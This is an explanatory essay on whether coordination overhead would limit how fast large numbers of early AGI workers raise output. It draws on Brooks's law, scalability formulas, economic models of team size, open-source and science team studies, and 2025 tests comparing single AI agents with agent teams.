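# Whether coordination overhead limits how quickly early AGI labor adds output

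## What the question asks, and what would count as a limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how quickly output would rise once such systems exist, and part of that disagreement is about organization. People who share a job have to divide it, keep each other informed, check the results and fit the pieces together, which takes time away from the job itself. AI workers would need organizing too, and they could arrive in larger numbers than any employer has ever had to absorb. This coordination overhead might limit what they add to output in the first months and years, or it might matter little.

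Suppose a company of 100 people that writes staff-scheduling software for hospitals can rent 10,000 AI workers next month, each about as capable as one of its skilled employees. In the first week its output probably hardly rises. The AI workers need access to the code and the customer records, and somebody has to find useful work for all of them. If each employee directed 100 AI workers, spending five minutes a day on each one would take more than eight hours. After a year the company may have put some AI workers in charge of others, rebuilt its products and dropped habits that slowed the work. Output could be a few times higher by then, or many times higher. After a decade the company may have split up or lost its market to a rival built around AI, and the way it was organized at the start will matter very little.

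Early AGI labor means the first AI workers that can do most cognitive jobs at about the level of a skilled person, available in large and fast-growing numbers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, defines a similar concept, "minimal AGI", which at least matches the average person, both at tasks and at working with others, but does not beat the best human at everything. The short run is the first few months or years after such workers appear, before firms, equipment and institutions have fully adjusted. Coordination overhead is the time and resources that go into dividing, assigning, communicating, checking and combining work instead of doing it.

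The large numbers are plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that a company like OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The estimate divides the text that OpenAI's models process in a day by the amount a person would get through. It is very rough, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it counts only the tasks that AI could already do. But hardware, unlike a human workforce, can double in a year.

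Counting workers is different from counting what they produce. Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools, with little or no human input between steps.) The 3.1 figure measures the total time the agents ran, so it does not mean that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues.

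### Ceiling, falling returns and delay

Someone who expects coordination to "limit" output may be making any of three claims, and they have very different consequences.

The strongest claim is that output has a ceiling it cannot pass however many workers join. For example, in an article, the MIT Sloan business school argues that because AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, the difficulty of checking it will "put a cap on" how fully the economy can realize the benefits of AGI. But this would be a true cap only if the amount of checking were fixed. The article cites AI coding tools, whose accuracy on one benchmark rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. That is evidence that production is growing faster than checking, but it doesn't show that checking cannot grow too. If checking can grow, even slowly, output keeps rising.

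Falling returns are a weaker claim. Each added worker still adds something, but less than the one before, so the curve keeps climbing while its slope flattens. Imas and colleagues give a worked example. In a firm of *m* workers, output per worker is

*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1)

Here *L* is the workers' competence at their tasks. The middle term is the gain from dividing work more finely, which grows quickly in a small firm and then levels off (φ is set at 7/4). The last term is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues, and it depends on *c*, the workers' ability to coordinate. When *c* is below 1, output per worker peaks at a "best size" of φ/(1−*c*) − 1. For coders with *c* = 3/4, the best size is six. Twelve coders produce 57.2 units in a single firm and 59.5 in two firms of six.

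If every worker at the hospital-software company, human or AI, has the coordination score of the average person in the example, about 0.78, then under this formula growing from 100 workers to 10,100 multiplies output by about 37. Perfect scaling would multiply it by 101. Each worker in the enlarged company produces roughly a quarter of what the same worker would produce in a team of seven. That is a large loss per worker, but the formula still sets no limit on total output. These numbers are illustrations of a mechanism, not measurements, and Imas and colleagues themselves call the formula a little "ad hoc".

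Their twelve coders also show that a limit on one firm need not limit the economy. If a company of 10,100 is unwieldy, its workers can form many small companies instead. How much this helps depends on the work. Many hospital systems can each have their own small supplier, but a single large product is harder to break up because separate firms would have to agree on how the parts fit, and some of the overhead would return as contracts and negotiations.

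A delay is a separate effect, visible only when output is plotted against time. The company might reach in month 18 the level it would have reached in month 3 without the overhead. It loses output only until it catches up.

In the first weeks, a lasting ceiling, falling returns and a delay can look exactly alike, because output is flat in all three cases. The differences appear when the company rents another 10,000 workers or waits. Neither raises output under a lasting ceiling. Adding workers helps somewhat if the problem is falling returns, and waiting is enough if the problem is a delay. Mixtures of the three are likely. A ceiling that exists only because 100 people must approve everything will lift when the company changes its approval rules, so what looked like a lasting ceiling in the spring may have been a delay.

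Falling returns don't imply slow growth either. Suppose output rises only with the square root of the number of workers, a much harsher penalty than in the example above. If the number of workers grows tenfold in a year, output still roughly triples.

### Telling coordination apart from other limits

The company's output could stall for reasons other than coordination. The data centers may have no more computing power to rent. A new scheduling system may need a trial on a real ward that lasts a full staff rota. The AI workers may still be unable to do some tasks. A regulator may have to approve the software before a hospital can use it. Demand is also limited by the number of hospitals. In the smaller of the two markets that Imas and colleagues describe, buyers will pay nothing for additional output once it reaches 200 units, however smoothly the suppliers run.

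In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, treats such limits as a question of "marginal returns to intelligence". More intelligence adds little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. His examples from biology are mostly of this kind. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and good data are hard to get. None of these limits is coordination overhead, though an outside observer would see the same result, many more minds and not much more output. A footnote in Tobias Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a study for the research organization RAND, lists the complexity of the remaining problems, the time that real-world experiments take, and the coordination costs of larger research teams as separate reasons why even superintelligent researchers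 might meet diminishing returns.

One test sorts most cases. Would the limit vanish if all the workers, people included, shared one mind?

The idea goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that if a single mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of society's resources would be a problem "purely one of logic". Real economies have a harder problem because the knowledge is scattered among people who each know something about their own time and place. A nurse manager knows which ward is short of staff on Fridays, but the programmer doesn't until somebody passes it on. If they shared one mind, they would need no meetings or handover notes, and there would be no duplicated work or misunderstandings. But the ward trial would take just as long, the regulator would be no quicker, and the data center would still be full.

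Serial work and checking are borderline cases. In serial work, steps must wait for earlier steps, so adding workers cannot speed it up. A single mind would have to wait too, so by this test the waiting is not coordination overhead. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a series of steps usually involves a series of handovers. Checking is partly coordination overhead. A reviewer who shared the author's mind would not need to work out what the author meant, but would still want to run the tests, because a single mind makes mistakes too.

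AI workers can still face coordination overhead, even when they are copies of one model with identical weights (the numbers set by training). If 10,000 copies are at work, one that has spent the morning in a hospital's records knows things that the other 9,999 do not, so knowledge is still scattered in the way Hayek described. Imas and colleagues point out that copies can hand over entire codebases and working notes without the losses of human conversation. This makes knowledge easier to share, but how much easier is an empirical question.

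### More copies, faster copies and better copies

An AI workforce can grow by adding workers, making them faster, or making them better, and forecasts often combine the three. Fortune (2026) described a later essay in which Amodei does this. He expects that by about 2027 the largest computing clusters will be able to run millions of AI instances, each at superhuman speed, and compares the result to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Coordination overhead mainly concerns the number of workers.

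Running more copies of an AI adds work in dividing tasks, keeping workers informed and combining results, while running each copy faster does not. A programmer who works ten times as fast finishes ten days of work in one day with no extra meetings, and speeds up serial steps that extra people could not shorten. The benefit shrinks where the fast worker has to wait for slow ones, such as a human who approves each change. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland separate the effects of numbers and speed by imagining companies that differ in workforce size, serial time and computing power. They argue that if a laboratory with fewer researchers and much less time would make far less progress on the same computing power, then one with many fast automated researchers should make far more. The comparison is an aid to judgment, but it shows that a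 forecast based on speed can hold even if large teams coordinate badly.

Better copies are a mixed case, because a copy can be better at the task or better at working with others. In the model by Imas and colleagues, raising the AI's task skills to superhuman levels raises output per copy in proportion but leaves the best size of an AI firm at about seven copies. Better coordination, meaning a higher *c*, increases the best size. The formula gives about 16 copies when *c* is 0.9 and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

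Whether AI labor can avoid coordination overhead is an open question. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review the reasons economists have given since the 1930s for why one giant firm does not run everything, and judge that these obstacles "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People talk slowly, know more than they can put into words and mostly prefer not to work, but software need not share these traits. Hadfield and Koh also warn that people may find AI agents harder to control and coordinate with than human colleagues, because the agents' workings are opaque. In the short run most organizations will contain both people and AI agents, so easy communication among the agents would solve only part of the problem.

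### The long run, and why it does not settle the short run

Some economic models find no lasting limit at all. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, an economist at Yale, studies an economy in which computing power can eventually do every kind of valuable work, at some finite cost in computation. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" work if output cannot keep growing without it, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. As computing power grows without bound, the economy automates all of this essential work. If all work is essential, output then approaches

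*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is human labor expressed as the computing power needed to replace it, and *A* is a constant. (If some inessential work stays with people, it adds a further term with an upper bound.) Output has become linear in computing power and labor. Another unit of computing power always adds *A*, whether it is the first or the trillionth, and as *Q* comes to dwarf *H*, ten times the computing power gives about ten times the output. There is no ceiling and there are no falling returns.

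We can learn less about coordination from Restrepo's analysis than it seems, because two of its assumptions exclude coordination overhead. The first is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. *The Great Inflection*, a debate on AI and growth published by Asterisk, sets out the usual defence, which is that one could always build an identical copy of everything that exists. That is reasonable for an economy that has had time to build a second set of factories and offices and hire managers to run them, but much less so for a company with 10,000 new workers and the same 100 people. The second assumption is that the economy arranges production efficiently at every moment, so nobody loses a year working out what to do with the new workers.

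Even with those assumptions, the result describes where the economy ends up as time goes to infinity, not when it gets there. The path depends on two things Restrepo takes as given: how fast computing power expands, and how fast algorithms make new kinds of work possible for it. If computing power is the scarcer of the two, automation proceeds gradually, and each additional unit of computing power adds less than the last until its value settles at *A*. Returns can therefore fall during the transition without any coordination overhead, so falling returns in the first years of early AGI labor would not by themselves show that coordination was the cause. If algorithms are the constraint, the path is uneven, and the value of computing power can jump when a new kind of work becomes possible.

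Sytsma's growth model for RAND covers 2025 to 2045. In it, an economy with autonomous AI agents grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that keeps AI as a tool. But Sytsma assumes that deployment succeeds without major transition costs and that the relationship between research effort and results follows its historical pattern. Restrepo leaves out the transition deliberately, since the subject is the long run. The equation would be the same whether an economy came close to the straight line after three years or after forty.

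## How communication and task dependencies limit a growing human team

Models of the distant future leave the first few years open, and the closest evidence on those years comes from people joining projects already under way. In the classic case, Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers, in the 1960s. When the project fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. His book about the experience, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), states what became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

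A man-month is the work one person does in one month. Brooks complained that managers treat men and months as interchangeable, as if ten people could do in one month whatever one person does in ten. This is roughly true of picking cotton, where the pickers don't need to talk to each other. Software projects usually don't work this way, because workers need training, they have to communicate with each other, and some tasks can't be divided.

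### Brooks's three causes

Newcomers have to learn the project, and the only people who can teach them are the ones doing the work. Suppose a hospital-software company adds five programmers to a team of five that is finishing a product. For a month the newcomers produce nothing, and teaching them takes half of the veterans' time. If the original five needed another three months, the enlarged team finishes in two and a quarter. But if they needed only one more month, the enlarged team takes a month and a quarter. When the original team has less than a month and a half of work left, the project ends before the newcomers have made up for the time spent training them, which is why Brooks's law is about late projects.

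Communication is a problem for a growing team because the number of links between workers grows faster than the number of workers. If each part of a task has to be coordinated with every other part, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate. Brooks pointed out that three workers need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four need six times as much. Fifty people have 1,225 possible links, and a company of 10,100 has about 51 million.

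A possible communication link between two people takes up no time until they use it. But suppose every pair has to talk for 15 minutes a week and everyone works 40 hours. The team's total time left for work then peaks at about 80 people, who spend half the week talking and get as much done as 40 people who don't have to talk. Beyond that size, each added person reduces the total, which reaches zero at 161 people.

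Some tasks cannot be divided, however well people communicate. Brooks's example is that bearing a child takes nine months, no matter how many women are assigned to it. Many software tasks are similar because debugging is sequential. A programmer often cannot see the next fault until someone has fixed the last one.

The three causes limit output in different ways. Training mostly delays output, since the burden ends when the newcomers are up to speed. An indivisible task sets a maximum speed for the project. Communication reduces how much output each added worker contributes, and in the example of the weekly talks, adding workers eventually lowers total output.

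Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and it has many exceptions. People who join early have time to make up for the time spent training them, and a programmer who already knows the code needs little training. Managers can also give newcomers a self-contained job, such as writing the documentation, which requires little coordination with the rest of the team.

### Amdahl's law and the universal scalability law

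Computer engineers ran into the same trouble with processors and wrote it down as formulas. The simplest is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction α of a job is serial work, *N* workers finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

*N* / (1 + α(*N* − 1))

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/α but never exceeds it. When 3% of the work is serial, the limit is about 33 times the speed of one worker. A team of 100 is already 25 times as fast, so adding 10,000 workers raises its speed by only a third.

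Amdahl's law has no term for communication. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added one. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives the result, the universal scalability law:

*C*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + α(*N* − 1) + β*N*(*N* − 1))

*C*(*N*) is the output of *N* workers as a multiple of the output of one. The numerator, *N*, is what they would produce if they never slowed each other down. The α term represents contention, the time workers lose waiting for something only one of them can use at a time, such as a locked file in a computer or a manager's signature in a company. The β term represents the work of keeping everyone's information consistent. Processors have to update their own copies of shared data when another processor changes it, much as programmers have to find out when a design has changed. *N*(*N* − 1) is twice the number of pairwise links, so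 the β term describes the same communication problem as Brooks.

Setting β to zero turns the formula back into Amdahl's law. With β above zero the curve has a peak, a difference that *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) stresses. Output is highest when *N* is the square root of (1 − α)/β, and past that size each added worker reduces the total. Here are some values for α = 0.03, meaning 3% serial work:

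| Workers | No communication cost (β = 0) | β = 0.0002 | β = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 70 | 22.8 | 17.3 | 22.1 |
| 220 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 | 32.3 | 4.3 | 19.6 |

When the communication coefficient β is 0.0002, output peaks at about 70 workers, who together produce about 17 times as much as one. Cutting β tenfold roughly triples the team size at which output peaks, to about 220 workers, but raises peak output by only about half, to about 26 times that of one worker. The gain is limited because serial work still caps output at about 33 times that of one worker.

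Reducing the serial work helps more in this example. If α falls tenfold and β stays at 0.0002, output still peaks near 70 workers, but the peak rises to 32 times the output of one worker. If both fall tenfold, the peak rises to 84 times. Each reduction raises output more when the other has also happened, so a forecast based only on how well AI workers communicate could be too high or too low. The values of α and β are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the hospital-software company or any company like it.

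Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) describes an alternative by the computer scientist John Gustafson, in which the work grows with the number of workers. The speedup is then α + (1 − α)*N*. With 3% serial work (α = 0.03), 10,100 workers do about 9,800 times as much as one. Linear speedup has been hard to achieve in practice, but the difference between the two assumptions matters for the economy. Amdahl's assumption fits a company that wants its next release sooner. If the company instead uses the new workers to build separate systems for hundreds of hospitals, its situation is closer to Gustafson's, as long as more hospitals want a system.

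### The best size for a team

A sensible manager would stop adding people before total output began to fall. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, examined what determines that stopping point. Adam Smith had argued that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their work. A village, for example, has too few patients to keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy thought that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit in modern economies.

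In their model, the net output of each member of a team of *n* people is

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

*B* is the benefit of specialization. The work consists of many tasks, all necessary, which the members split equally, so each person in a larger team has fewer tasks and gets better at them. *H* is general knowledge, which makes time spent learning a specialty more productive. *C* is the coordination cost per member. It includes misunderstandings, tasks that fail to fit together, and conflicts of interest. People shirk more when they get a smaller share of the result, and a specialist whom nobody can replace can hold out for more money. The team is at its best size when another member would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

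Pediatricians are one of their examples. Most do not specialize in a single childhood disease, even in a big city with enough patients, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Cancer and liver disease are exceptions because detecting and treating them takes so much knowledge that specialization is worth the trouble.

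The best team size can be very sensitive to the cost of coordination. Becker and Murphy leave the functions general, but if, for illustration, *B* is 10√*n* and *C* is *n*, the best team has 25 members. Halving the coordination cost raises the best size to 100 members, each producing twice as much as before. The gain is much larger than in Gunther's formula, where extra workers never make each other more productive, because here a bigger team makes each member better at the job.

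More knowledge (a higher *H*) also raises the limit, because it increases the gains from specialization and therefore the optimal team size. Becker and Murphy note that probably no more than 15% of American doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% when they wrote. Coordination costs limited the division of labor throughout that period but did not hold it at one level.

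One way organizations have long reduced coordination overhead is modular design, which splits a product into parts that people can build separately as long as they follow a few rules about how the parts connect. If 100 people all have to coordinate with each other, there are 4,950 links between them. If they instead work in ten groups of ten, and each group has one representative who talks to the other representatives, there are 495.

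Hierarchy also reduces the number of communication links. With ten people under each manager, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers. Since everyone except the person at the top reports to one boss, the organization has 11,110 links, compared with almost 62 million if everybody talked to everybody. The managers add about 11% to the headcount. A less visible drawback is that a message between two workers in different branches may have to pass through seven managers, each of whom can delay it or get it wrong. The number of layers depends on the span of control, which is how many people one manager can direct and check.

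Parts that people build separately still have to fit together. Herbsleb and Grinter, then at Bell Laboratories, studied a Lucent software project spread over several sites and found that integration, where the parts have to work together, was the hardest step. A divided organization might be expected to have this trouble, since code tends to mirror the structure of the organization that writes it. Much of the trouble came from the loss of informal contact between people at different sites.

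### Output per head in open-source software

Open-source projects are convenient for testing these ideas because their public records contain every change to the code, with its date and author. There has also been a long dispute about these projects.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, examined 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window of a project's history, they compared the number of active developers with the number of commits (saved sets of changes). On average, output grew faster than proportionally with the number of active developers, the opposite of what Brooks would lead one to expect. It grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by 2.5 on average, and by 2.8 for the Apache web server.

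They proposed two explanations for why output per head can rise with group size. The first is that one person's work prompts work by others. A developer adds a feature, somebody notices a bug in it, and a third person sees a new use for it. The second is statistical. A few people do most of the work in open-source projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them, so output per head can rise even if nobody helps anybody else. For Apache, the spread of contributions would by itself imply an exponent of only about 1.1, below the measured 1.5, so unusually productive people may not be the whole explanation there. Deadlines could also matter. If a deadline brings in more developers and makes each of them busier, output per head will be high when the group is large, even if group size itself has no effect.

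Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2016 study of 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers. They counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member and measured output by the number of characters changed. According to the summary in Maillart and Sornette's *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), output per team member was proportional to team size to the power −0.86. If a team doubled in size, output per member fell by 45% and total output rose by only about 10%.

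Much of that drop occurred because larger teams had a smaller share of their members at work in any given week, which is common among volunteers but less so among employees. Output per developer active in a given week fell less, by 22% with each doubling of team size. Team size explained only 25% of the variation in output per member and 8% of the variation in output per active developer.

Output per person can fall as a team grows for reasons other than coordination overhead. Psychologists call this decline the Ringelmann effect, after a French engineer who noticed that people each contribute less as their group grows, and one standard explanation is loss of motivation. To look for overhead, Scholtes and colleagues traced who had to edit whose code. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes the density of these editing links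 as a proxy for coordination overhead. Productivity fell most steeply in projects where the links per developer grew fastest, as Brooks's account would predict, but this correlation doesn't establish that overhead caused the decline.

Maillart and Sornette replied that the two results might not conflict. The productivity gain they had found faded above 30 to 50 active developers, and Scholtes and colleagues had chosen projects with more than 50 contributors. On this reading, adding developers raises output per person in small groups but lowers it in large ones.

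This compromise explains only part of the disagreement, because the answer depended more on the method than on the projects. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, rebuilt both methods and ran each on the other side's projects. Scholtes's method showed output per head falling in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample, while Sornette's method showed it rising in 55 of the 58 projects Scholtes had used.

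Gut and Goldman traced some of this disagreement to a bias in each method. Sornette's calculation kept only the periods with a statistically strong relationship, which excluded many periods with little or no relationship. Scholtes's calculation included each project's first days, when a founder often uploads months of earlier work at once. This makes the first one or two people appear far more productive than they were, so later, larger teams look worse by comparison. After Gut and Goldman corrected both biases, the methods still differed by about 49 percentage points in the share of projects with rising output per head.

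Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, had meanwhile tried to build a better sample. Scholtes was a co-author, so the study was not independent. They began with 125 million repositories on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and found that only 1.4% were original, collaborative projects. Most of those were tiny, so a random sample would have provided almost no information about large teams. They therefore sampled across ten bands of team size, from 2 to 1,711 members, and ended up with 201 projects. They also compared eight measures of productivity, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code, and found them closely correlated.

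Doubling a team reduced output per member by 22% to 30%, so total output rose by 40% to 56%. Output therefore grew slightly faster than the square root of team size, with no sign of a ceiling. If the same relationship held from 100 workers to 10,100, far outside the range of the data, output would grow by a factor of 9 to 19.

These figures hold constant how many colleagues' code each developer edits and what share of the editing is of other people's code. Growth would normally change both, so 22% to 30% is not the full effect of adding people. Developers who edited a larger share of other people's code were markedly less productive. Those who edited the code of more colleagues were more productive, though on some measures a larger team also reduced their productivity more. The effect of size is less clear for very small teams. Two of the eight measures suggested a best size, of 7 or 19 people,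 but it disappeared once Gote and colleagues accounted for the pattern of collaboration.

Commercial projects might behave differently from volunteer ones. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry data by Lavazza and colleagues, who in most cases could not establish either an advantage or a disadvantage of scale. The remaining cases included some of each. Results can also depend on the software researchers use to extract the raw records. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three studies of software development with four extraction tools. The conclusions of two studies held across the tools, but those of the third did not.

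The evidence seems to best support diminishing returns in teams of more than a few dozen people, but the size of the decline is uncertain, and it is unclear whether returns also diminish in smaller teams. Even in the most pessimistic of these estimates, doubling a team raises total output by 10%.

### Work split across sites

Output per person does not show how long people spend waiting for answers. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) combined a company's records of changes to its software with a survey of its staff. Work items that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar items done at one site. Their earlier *An Empirical Study of Global Software Development* (2001) found that cross-site work also needed more people for changes of the same size and complexity.

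An item can take two and a half times as long without requiring two and a half times as much work, because while a programmer in one country waits for a colleague in another, both can work on other things. If a company has many independent items, the delay may hardly affect how many it finishes in a year. But when ten items must be done in sequence, the delays add up, and a ten-week job takes 25 weeks.

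### Large and small teams in science

In research, the number of papers or lines of code may matter less than whether anything in them is new. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a preprint of an article that *Nature* published in 2019, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each one with a disruption index:

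*D* = (*N*_F − *N*_B) / (*N*_F + *N*_B + *N*_R)

For a given paper, *N*_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *N*_B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *N*_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is close to 1 for a paper that makes its predecessors obsolete, and close to −1 for one that people always cite alongside its predecessors because it develops their ideas.

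Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one to fifty members, disruption dropped by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, and 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists in larger and smaller teams and controlled for the subject of each paper.

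In October 2026, Huang and Xie challenged this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argue that the index is biased against papers with long reference lists. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite one of them, and larger teams cite more. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. It also rose with team size on their new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores.

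Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, objecting mainly to the new index. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper cannot get a negative score, and most reference lists contain many obscure works, so a famous paper will look disruptive almost automatically. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the old index classes as developing earlier work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references, multi-author teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work.

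The objection to the new index is good because it follows from the arithmetic, but it does not apply to Huang and Xie's experiment with deleted references, which used the old index. The effect of team size on disruption may also be very small. After adjusting for changes in citation habits, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) found that disruption rises slightly with team size, but teams of 2 and 25 differ by only 0.09 of a standard deviation, about the level of noise. Until researchers settle this, it would be unwise to assume that a large AI workforce must be bad at new ideas.

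None of these indices measures output per person. Wu and colleagues found that teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper. This doesn't establish that larger teams produce less per person, because scientists work on several papers at once and author lists don't record how much time each one spent.

### Big teams get different projects

All these studies share a problem. Nobody assigned people to teams at random, so large and small teams differ in much more than size.

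The bias can go in either direction. A popular open-source project attracts contributors because it is going well, which makes large teams look productive. But a manager may add people to a project because it is in trouble, which makes large teams look unproductive. Old projects also tend to have both more developers and more code that is risky to change. In science, team size depends on the kind of work, since a particle detector needs hundreds of people and a review article needs one or two. Huang and Xie report that Nobel-winning papers average 6.45 authors, against 2.22 for comparable papers, but a promising experiment may attract both collaborators and prizes.

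Comparing work by the same scientist removes differences between people, but not between projects. A chemist may join twenty colleagues for an expensive experiment and write alone when she has an odd idea. Gote and colleagues' statistical controls have a similar weakness, because they can adjust only for what the records contain.

If managers choose team sizes reasonably well, as Becker and Murphy assume, then the large teams in the data are large because their work suits a large team, and they had years to grow and organize themselves around it. A company that suddenly receives 10,000 early AGI workers in a month has not chosen its size this way, so it might do worse than these studies suggest until it reorganizes (how quickly firms can take in people is a separate question). A fair test would suddenly give some companies many more workers and others none, but there is no such experiment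 with human workers on anything like this scale.

### Which causes would apply to AI copies

Some tasks must be done in order, whether people or AI copies do them. For example, 10,000 copies cannot fix a fault until one of them has found it.

Contention and out-of-date information would also affect AI workers. Gunther's law was developed for computers, whose processors queue for shared memory and work from old copies of data, so neither penalty depends on human failings. AI workers can exchange information much faster than people, which should make β smaller. It will not be zero while the parts of a product depend on each other and different copies of the AI are changing them at the same time.

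The time spent training newcomers should change the most. Each human newcomer needs an introduction to the code. Once one AI worker has figured out how the scheduling system fits together, it can write that down for all the others, or the company can make copies of that worker, which would already know it. The veterans still have to explain whatever nobody wrote down, but perhaps only once instead of once per recruit. The work lost in Brooks's first month would then be about the same for ten newcomers as for ten thousand.

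Several other factors that slow growing teams are specific to people. Copies of one model aren't separated by time zones and don't compete for shares of the profit, and they may not put in less effort in large groups the way people do. But the departments and companies that run them will still have conflicting interests, and an AI worker that finishes at 2 a.m. may have to wait until 9 a.m. for a person to approve the result.

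Copies of an AI would also lose some of the advantages of human teams. If large groups do well partly because they are more likely to include an outstanding programmer, identical copies would not get that benefit. They may also gain less from specialization. In Becker and Murphy's model, people start out identical and get better at their jobs by narrowing them, but a worker already skilled at nearly everything has less to gain from this. Both the benefit and the coordination overhead of a larger team would then be lower than for people, and we cannot tell from theory alone whether the best team would be larger or smaller.

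The penalty for editing other people's code is harder to predict. An AI copy that opens a file written by another copy will recognize the coding habits, but it won't know the reasons for each decision unless the other copy recorded them. Tests of teams of AI agents can measure the size of this penalty.

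## What happens when AI agents are added to a team

Coordination overhead is easier to measure in AI agents than in people, because one agent and a team can attempt the same job under the same conditions. Every agent can start identical, and none remembers the last attempt. In the tests so far, some teams nearly doubled a single agent's score and others failed completely. Most of the controlled tests used models from 2025, which were much weaker than early AGI labor would be. The largest projects, with hundreds of agents or more, ran on newer models, but they were demonstrations rather than controlled tests.

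### Splitting a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step simply joins their answers together. In a centralized team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results. The members of a decentralized team discuss the problem with each other, and a hybrid team combines a lead agent with some direct discussion. Kim and colleagues tried all of these with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations. These are the average scores of the single agents and of the best kind of team:

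| Tasks | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) |

Differences of a few points mean little here. For the command-line and software tasks, each model and team attempted only 20 problems, so an individual score could easily be off by 20 points.

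The agents' records suggest a plausible explanation for the large differences. Financial analysis divides naturally. One agent could read the regulatory news while a second went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one at a time and covered less material. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was useful.

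Kim and colleagues also concluded that using a team stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. If that is right, better models will gain less from teamwork. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the evidence that the type of task matters. It comes from only six sets of tasks, and the office tasks don't fit the pattern well. The pattern was also no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for the dependence between results on the same set of tasks. A test with a maximum score exaggerates the pattern too, since an agent that already solves 90% of the problems has little left to gain. Employers can avoid this limit by giving better workers harder jobs.

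Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so a team of three split one agent's thinking three ways and used some of it on messages. This is a sensible way to isolate coordination overhead, but a company that rents 10,000 AI workers gets far more thinking than it had before. The losses in the table show how much coordination can reduce what a fixed amount of thinking produces, which doesn't imply that a company's output would fall if it added workers.

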